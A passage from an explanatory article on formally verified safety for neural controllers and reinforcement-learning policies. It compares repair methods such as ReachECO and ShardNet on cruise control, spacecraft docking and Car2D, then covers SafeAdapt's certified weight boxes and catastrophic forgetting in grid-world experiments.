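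The NCubeV loop's fine-tuning changed the action in almost six times as many states as ReachECO, but the average change across all states was the same. In the states each method altered, the average change was therefore about 0.08 for fine-tuning and about 0.44 for ReachECO. The loop was also slow, and its running time varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 1,188 seconds.

REASSURE changed the least. It started from a single network by another research group, and that network was already safer than most of the five cruise controllers, so there was less to correct. NCubeV could not check the patched network because it doesn't support that network's structure. A designer who needs a proof therefore still doesn't have one, although this is no evidence that the repair failed. The patch added 2,350 numerical parameters, whereas ReachECO's patch for the same task used about 129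 small lookup tables.

STLGym did worst. Kresse and colleagues ran it five times from the same trained policy and tested each run at ten points during training. Results varied greatly between runs, and in some the reward fell sharply. At every test point, the policy still collided from some starting states close to the losing set, so they didn't attempt a formal proof. The new reward depends only on the gap, not on comfort, which may explain part of the lost reward.

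ReachECO had an advantage over STLGym in that comparison because its search was limited to full braking, which is the correct remedy in this task. STLGym's training did not include this information. A general search over 11 possible actions was not feasible for gaps of up to 100 metres, because it would have had to cover at least 11 steps, giving at least 11¹¹ (about 285 billion) sequences.

This knowledge made the search much faster for gaps of up to 30 metres. The general search took 163 seconds on average without learning the losing set and 29 seconds when it learned the set during the search. It took 5 seconds with full braking as the only candidate and 3 seconds with the exact losing set.

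### Docking a spacecraft

The second task is to steer a small spacecraft to a docking point. The state consists of two position coordinates and two velocities, and the speed limit falls from about 0.41 metres per second at 100 metres from the dock to 0.2 at the dock. No entrant in a 2025 competition for verifying neural controllers could certify the task's full starting region. ReachECO certified three of its own controllers from a larger starting region all the way to the dock, a trip of more than 850 time steps. However, the competition's controller was a conventional neural network, so the two results concern different policies.

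| Controller | Safe runs before repair | Cells changed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5 | 0.25 hours |
| 2 | 100% | 0 | 0.38 hours |
| 3 | 75.9% | 3,309 | 1.09 hours |

The policy divides the state space into about 690 million cells, so even the repair of the third controller changed less than 0.001 per cent of them. The patch still nearly doubled the size of the circuit, adding about 6,400 lookup tables to the original controller's 6,900 or so, because the circuit must recognise each repaired cell individually.

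Kresse and colleagues also estimated the size of a patch made without reachability analysis. It would correct every dangerous action in all safe cells, including those the spacecraft never enters from its starting region. For the first controller, it would need at least 92,000 additional lookup tables instead of 50.

### A possible collision that no simulation found

In the third task, Car2D, a car has to drive past two obstacles to a goal. The original controller had no violations in 1,000 simulated runs from its starting region, but reachability analysis found a possible violation at the third time step, so certification failed. ReachECO took 42 seconds to find a repair that passed. The repair changed the steering in 39 of the policy's 40,000 cells, including some that the simulated car almost never entered.

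Kresse and colleagues can't say whether they removed a rare fault or responded to a false alarm. The simulations don't show which, because even if one run in 1,000 ended in a collision on average, there would be about a 37% chance of seeing none in 1,000 runs.

ReachECO removes some false alarms before it changes anything. To save time, the verifier merges boxes that lie in the same cell, and when a merged box fails, it repeats the step without merging. Before it accepts a failure between two decisions, it also divides the time between them into 100 segments instead of 10. But unlike the verifier by Vinzent and colleagues, it doesn't search for a real trajectory that reaches the unsafe set. The suspected violation in Car2D is only three steps from the start, so a targeted search over the starting states might have found a real violation if there was one.

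A false alarm matters less to the designer here than it does with fine-tuning. At worst, ReachECO changed 39 cells unnecessarily, and the new controller's certificate is valid either way. The first docking controller suggests that such changes can be harmless. It was safe in every simulated run and needed changes in five cells, and its average reward was the same to three decimal places before and after. Kresse and colleagues don't report rewards for Car2D.

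### Limits of the approach

A designer can't apply ReachECO to an ordinary neural network that has already been trained, because the policy has to be built on cells from the start. The cruise control task has two state variables and the other two tasks have four, and Kresse and colleagues call higher dimensions the most important open challenge. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) note more generally, in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, that repair methods with formal guarantees often struggle with larger and more complex networks, while search-based methods can handle these networks but may locate the fault less precisely.

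The method also needs the equations of motion, and Kresse and colleagues derived separate bounds on the system's movement for each task. If the equations are inaccurate, the certificate may not hold for the real system. In the cruise control task, the car in front never changes its speed, so the proof doesn't cover sudden braking by that car.

*ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) criticises verification-guided repair because it may fail and because safety can conflict with performance during training. Chung and Kousik instead build the safety rule into the network. The network's last layer moves any unsafe output to the nearest point in one of several safe regions, and a second network chooses the region. A poor choice makes the action less efficient but not unsafe. The policy therefore stays safe throughout training, and the designer can optimise performance separately.

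This works only if the designer already has a set of states that the system can always stay within, the same kind of knowledge that made ReachECO's repairs fast. Chung and Kousik tested ShardNet on double integrators, simple systems in which the controller sets an object's acceleration. Every run that began in a verified set stayed safe, and ShardNet's loss on the performance objective was a third of an earlier repair method's.

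## Grid worlds: keeping a verified property while training continues

Repair methods such as ReachECO start with a controller that fails verification. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) instead starts with a policy that already satisfies its safety property but has to learn a new task. If the designer verifies the policy again only after retraining, the property may already be broken. Before the new training starts, the method therefore certifies a region of weights throughout which the property holds. During training, it moves any weight that leaves the region back to the edge, so the policy still has the property whenever training stops.

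### Catastrophic forgetting

A network that learns one task after another is prone to catastrophic forgetting of the earlier ones. As with policy churn, the cause is that different states share the same weights. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, reduce the effect with elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to weights that mattered for the old task. Training on the new task then minimises

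new loss + (λ/2) × sum over all weights of F × (weight − old weight)².

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty and F measures how important each weight was to the old task. To estimate F, the program squares the gradient of the log-probability of the network's outputs on that task and averages the result over examples. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value, with stiffer springs for more important weights.

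They tested the method on agents that learned ten Atari games in turn. Each game earned up to 1 point, for human-level play, for a maximum total of 10. With ordinary training the total stayed below 1, while agents trained with the penalty learned to play several games. In a separate test on handwritten digits, they applied the penalty with equal strength to every weight. The network then remembered the first task better but could not learn the second one properly.

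A spring never holds a weight completely still. Suppose a weight w starts at 0 and the new loss is (w − 1)²/2. With the penalty, the total is smallest at

w = 1/(1 + λF).

If λF is 9, the weight still moves to 0.1. A change of that size can break a property, as it did in the network with two hidden neurons. F is also an average over sampled states, so weights that matter only in rare, dangerous states may get little protection.

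### Robots that forget a safety limit

Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated robots still stay within safety limits when conditions change, in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*. In one task, the running robot HalfCheetah loses or regains a leg every million steps and has a speed limit of about 3.2 metres per second. PPO exceeded the limit on an average of 7,368 steps per task. Adding elastic weight consolidation lowered this only to 6,423. When Coursey and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the reward each time the robot exceeded the limit, the number fell to 393, and the average reward fell from 2,037 to 1,631.

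The same penalty hurt task performance much more for a robotic arm that had to work around a coffee mug without tipping it. It reduced total safety cost by about 80%, but the success rate fell from 88% to 14%.

Without the penalty, elastic weight consolidation had little safe behaviour to preserve, because the reward did not include the safety limits. CPO, an algorithm that trains with such limits, gives clearer evidence of forgetting. Its violations rose sharply when the arm's task changed from closing a tap to pushing a button, and again when the button task returned, even though the rule about the mug stayed the same throughout.

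Coursey and colleagues limit only average costs and leave open how to enforce rules that a policy must never break. It is also hard to predict how much damage a change of task will do. According to *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), nobody has yet quantified how forgetting in reinforcement learning depends on the similarity between tasks.

### A box of weights

The alternative to pulling weights back toward their earlier values is to set hard limits on them. InterContiNet, the method in *Continual Learning with Guarantees via Weight Interval Constraints* (2022), gives every weight an interval and keeps it there during later training. Together, the intervals form a box with one dimension per weight. In *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025), Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues search for the largest box they can certify, since a larger one leaves more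 room for learning. SafeAdapt uses their technique.

Suppose that, in a single state, a network scores a safe action w1 = 2 and an unsafe action w2 = 1. If w1 may change by up to a and w2 by up to b, the safe score is at least 2 − a and the unsafe score is at most 1 + b. The safe action keeps the higher score as long as a + b is less than 1. The method maximises log a + log b, which keeps the widths equal under this limit, so both approach 0.5.

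Suppose the program allows each value to move by up to 0.4 in either direction. Then w1 must stay between 1.6 and 2.4, and w2 between 0.6 and 1.4. If a training step raises w2 to 1.8, the program sets it back to 1.4, and the safe action still scores higher. But the box also excludes harmless changes. Raising both scores by 3, to 5 and 4, would keep the safe action ahead, yet those values lie far outside the box.

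For a whole network, the program bounds the outputs by interval propagation, as Wei and Liu did for networks with interval weights. Each calculation takes at most about four times as much computation as an ordinary run of the network. The program uses gradients to widen the box, and increases a penalty whenever the worst-case output violates the property. Because the box can still become too wide, the program saves several boxes during the process and checks them separately.

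Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues found that the best boxes for learning a second task appeared early in the search, so larger boxes were not necessarily more useful. Later growth seemed to go mostly to weights that hardly affect the output, while the weights needed for the second task stayed almost fixed.

### Image and text classifiers

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the technique on supervised learning, where the property was a minimum accuracy on earlier tasks. Accuracy on a sample is only an estimate, so a guarantee about new examples needs a safety margin. For N independent examples and an accepted error probability β, the margin is

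√(ln(1/β) / (2N)).

With 1,000 examples and β = 5%, it is 3.9 percentage points. The formula assumes that the program did not use the same examples to shape the box.

In one test, a network learned the ten handwritten digits two at a time. Its average accuracy was competitive with that of elastic weight consolidation and other standard methods, and its accuracy had a guaranteed minimum. Training on two pairs took 43 seconds, including 13 for the box, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training and 70 for InterContiNet.

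But the box can be too small for the network to learn a new task well. In a harder version of the test, the network had to distinguish all the digits seen so far, and its accuracy on the second pair averaged only 20%. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most for the first pair raised this to 39%, because the program could then make the box wider for the other weights. The best result, 73%, required some examples of the second pair in advance. The program used them to identify the weights the new task would need, and froze the other 82.5%. Results varied widely between runs, and this last method works only if the designer knows the next task.

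In their experiments on fine-tuning foundation models, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained only a single linear layer, which classified texts using lists of numbers produced by large models from OpenAI and other companies. They trained the layer to detect hate speech in one dataset, certified a box for it and updated it on five other datasets. They did the same for a classifier of sentiment in English reviews, which they updated on other languages. Accuracy on the new tasks was sometimes slightly lower than without the box, but often close to that of a baseline with elastic weight consolidation, and the guaranteed accuracy on the old task was well above trivial.

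The large models themselves did not change in these tests, so the results don't show that anyone can fine-tune a foundation model's own weights with such a guarantee. Similarly, in the test on photographs (CIFAR10), only the classifier on top of an image network kept learning after the first task.

### Listing the dangerous states

A classifier's test examples stay the same when its weights change, but an updated policy may visit states that the old one never reached. SafeAdapt avoids this problem by covering every state in which the policy could make an unsafe move.

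In the grid world Frozen Lake, an agent moves up, down, left or right across the ice. It gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and the episode ends if it falls into a hole. For each cell, a program marks as unsafe every action that could lead into a hole on the next step. If the only hole next to a cell is on the right, then "right" is unsafe and the other three actions are safe. A cell with at least one unsafe action is a critical state. The property is that in every critical state, the policy's highest-scoring action is safe.

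This property concerns single decisions, but here it protects whole episodes. An agent that starts on the ice and never takes a step that could lead into a hole will never fall into one. This approach works only if every critical state has a safe action, which is not true in some tasks. In the cruise control task, a car in the losing set has no safe action, so the designer would have to know that set and forbid the earlier actions that lead into it.

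Random movement can cause the same difficulty, because SafeAdapt counts an action as unsafe if it has any chance of leading into a hole. If the ice were slippery and the agent could slide sideways, a cell with holes above it and to its right would have no safe action, since even a move left or down could end in a hole.

### A test for the most likely action

The highest-scoring action is either safe or unsafe, so gradient-based training can't improve this property gradually. SafeAdapt instead uses the total probability that the policy assigns to the safe actions. If a state has k safe actions and their total probability exceeds k/(k + 1), the most likely action is safe.

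The k safe actions have a total probability above k/(k + 1), so their average is above 1/(k + 1), and at least one of them is above that value. The unsafe actions have a total probability below 1 − k/(k + 1) = 1/(k + 1), so each of them is below that value. The most likely action is therefore safe.

With two safe and two unsafe actions, the threshold is 2/3. If the safe actions have probabilities of 0.35 each, their total of 0.7 passes. The unsafe actions share the remaining 0.3, so neither can exceed 0.35. If the safe actions instead have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, and the unsafe ones 0.3 and 0.1, the safe total of 0.6 fails the test, even though the policy would choose the safe action with probability 0.5.

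A low total is therefore inconclusive and can be another false alarm. In their Proposition 1, Anisimov and colleagues state that a total at or below the threshold means the chosen action is unsafe, but their appendix proves that it is certainly unsafe only if the total is below 1/(u + 1), where u is the number of unsafe actions. With two safe and two unsafe actions, the chosen action could be either safe or unsafe when the total is between 1/3 and 2/3. The mistake doesn't affect the guarantee, which relies only on high totals.

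SafeAdapt can reduce these false alarms by sharpening the probabilities, which leaves their order unchanged. In the failed example, squaring the four values gives 0.25, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.01. Scaling these to add up to 1 gives the safe actions a total of 0.72, which passes.

The program applies one threshold to all critical states, based on the state with the most safe actions. If some state has three safe actions, the total must exceed 3/4 in every critical state, even those with only one safe action, where 1/2 would be enough. Once it has certified a box, it trains the policy with PPO and clips each weight to its interval after every update.

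### Ten runs in two small worlds

Anisimov and colleagues tested SafeAdapt on a 4 × 4 Frozen Lake and on Poisoned Apple, a 5 × 5 grid in which the agent collects good apples and should avoid poisoned ones. The new task had holes or apples in different places. They compared SafeAdapt with ordinary PPO fine-tuning and with elastic weight consolidation, using ten random seeds. In the table, the two safety columns and the old reward refer to the old task.

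| World | Policy | Critical states with a safe choice | Safe episodes | Old reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Before the update | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 88% | 10% | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| | Elastic weight consolidation | 94% | 60% | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Poisoned Apple | Before the update | 100% | 100% | 1.96 | −0.04 |
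| | Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| | Elastic weight consolidation | 93% | 100% | 1.02 | 0.86 |
| | SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.96 |

On Frozen Lake, ordinary fine-tuning left the policy safe in 88% of critical states but in only 10% of episodes. The 88% was the same in every run, which fits one wrong choice among eight critical states. A policy that always takes its highest-scoring action repeats the same route, so the 10% probably means that one of the ten policies avoided the holes, while a single wrong choice on the route made each of the others fall in.

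In Poisoned Apple, the agents' routes avoided the states with unsafe choices, so every episode was safe under all three methods. A test that only simulated episodes would have missed the damage. The averages for elastic weight consolidation are consistent with nine runs that ended like ordinary fine-tuning and one in which the policy kept its old behaviour and failed to adapt.

SafeAdapt preserved safety on the old task, but not always the ability to complete it. One of the ten Frozen Lake policies apparently no longer reached the old goal. In Poisoned Apple, the reward on the old task fell from 1.96 to 0.91. This drop is about the value of one good apple, and ordinary fine-tuning caused exactly the same drop.

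### Larger lakes

On another set of Frozen Lake layouts, Anisimov and colleagues enlarged the grid but kept the same network. The first three columns of figures give the share of critical states with a safe choice on the old task. The last two give the share of runs in which SafeAdapt's policy reached each goal.

| Grid | Ordinary fine-tuning | Elastic weight consolidation | SafeAdapt | Old goal | New goal |
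|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 53% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 6 × 6 | 52% | 74% | 100% | 80% | 100% |
| 8 × 8 | 49% | 79% | 100% | 88% | 88% |

Agents trained with the other two methods, ordinary fine-tuning and elastic weight consolidation, always reached the new goal. On the old task, however, the fine-tuned agents fell into a hole in every run, and those trained with elastic weight consolidation did so in at least 70% of runs on each grid. SafeAdapt first failed to learn the new task on the largest grid.

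Anisimov and colleagues report ten seeds for each of the three grid sizes, but the 8 × 8 averages and their spread are consistent with seven successes in eight runs. If they left out runs in which they couldn't prepare or certify a starting policy, the averages would overstate how often the whole procedure works.

### How much the box adds

These experiments show that a certified region works, but the grids are so small that verifying after training would also be easy. If the first lake has eight critical states, running the network eight times shows whether the property still holds. A program could do this after every update and undo any that break the property. Lu and colleagues tried something similar when repairing two controllers and found no acceptable step, whereas clipping can keep part of an update.

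The comparison also omits a simple baseline, ordinary fine-tuning with examples of safe actions mixed in. SafeAdapt already uses a list of the safe actions in every critical state, which could supply those examples. A few extra examples were enough for nearly all of Pham and Sun's aircraft networks. Anisimov and colleagues ran elastic weight consolidation without the list and with one penalty strength, λ = 5,000, in both worlds. A stronger penalty might have preserved more safety but reduced the new rewards.

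A box could be more useful when the people who update a policy cannot verify it themselves. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues suggest that a publisher could certify a box and let customers fine-tune inside it. They also point to US Food and Drug Administration guidelines that allow planned updates to medical software if the manufacturer can show in advance that the updates are safe.

### Conditions on the guarantee

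SafeAdapt can't repair a property that already fails. If the starting policy chooses an unsafe action in any critical state, no box around its weights can be safe, and the program stops. Anisimov and colleagues therefore first trained their policies on the list of safe actions until they were safe in every critical state. A designer with a faulty policy would need to do the same, or use one of the repair methods above, before computing a box.

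The guarantee also covers only the old task, so the agent can still fall into the new task's holes during or after training. It assumes that the policy always takes its highest-scoring action, but PPO samples actions randomly during training. If the list omits an unsafe action, the policy may take that action even though the certificate is valid.

The proof also doesn't ensure that the box contains a policy that does well on the new task. If two tasks give the network identical observations but require opposite actions, no policy can satisfy both. Frozen Lake avoids this conflict by giving the network a signal that identifies the task. If that signal is reliable, the designer could also keep the old network for the old task and train a separate one for the new task. Poisoned Apple has no such signal, so it is the more demanding test in this respect.

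When an agent learns a sequence of tasks, its weights must stay inside the boxes for all earlier tasks. The range of allowed weights can only shrink, unless the designer keeps old data and computes a new box around the current weights. SafeAdapt's experiments cover only two tasks.

Deeper networks also leave less room for the weights to change. In a chain of ten layers with a single weight of 1 in each, changing every weight by up to 10% means an input of 1 can produce any output from about 0.35 to 2.59. To keep the output within 10% of its old value, each weight may change by less than 1%. These bounds are exact, whereas interval propagation in real networks gives looser ones. Because uncertainty from the early layers grows in every later one, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that the early layers of a deep network may end up practically frozen. The policy networks in the SafeAdapt experiments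 had only two hidden layers, with 64 or 256 neurons each.

*InTAct* (2025) argues that limits on weights take a lot of computation and are not always enough to keep a network's behaviour stable. It limits the values of the neurons instead, an idea similar to the layer certificates that Pham and Sun used for aircraft networks.

SafeAdapt's proof also needs a finite set of states, because the program has to list every critical one. CertAlign, a later method by the same researchers, goes beyond grid worlds. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual RL via Certified Alignment*, Anisimov, Wicker and Belardinelli tested it on Frozen Lake and on Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, and report that only CertAlign preserved the old behaviour both provably and in practice. Lunar Lander has continuous positions and speeds, so no finite list can contain all its states. A proof based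 on such a list would cover only the listed states. To extend it to the rest, a designer would need bounds that hold over whole regions of states as well as regions of weights.
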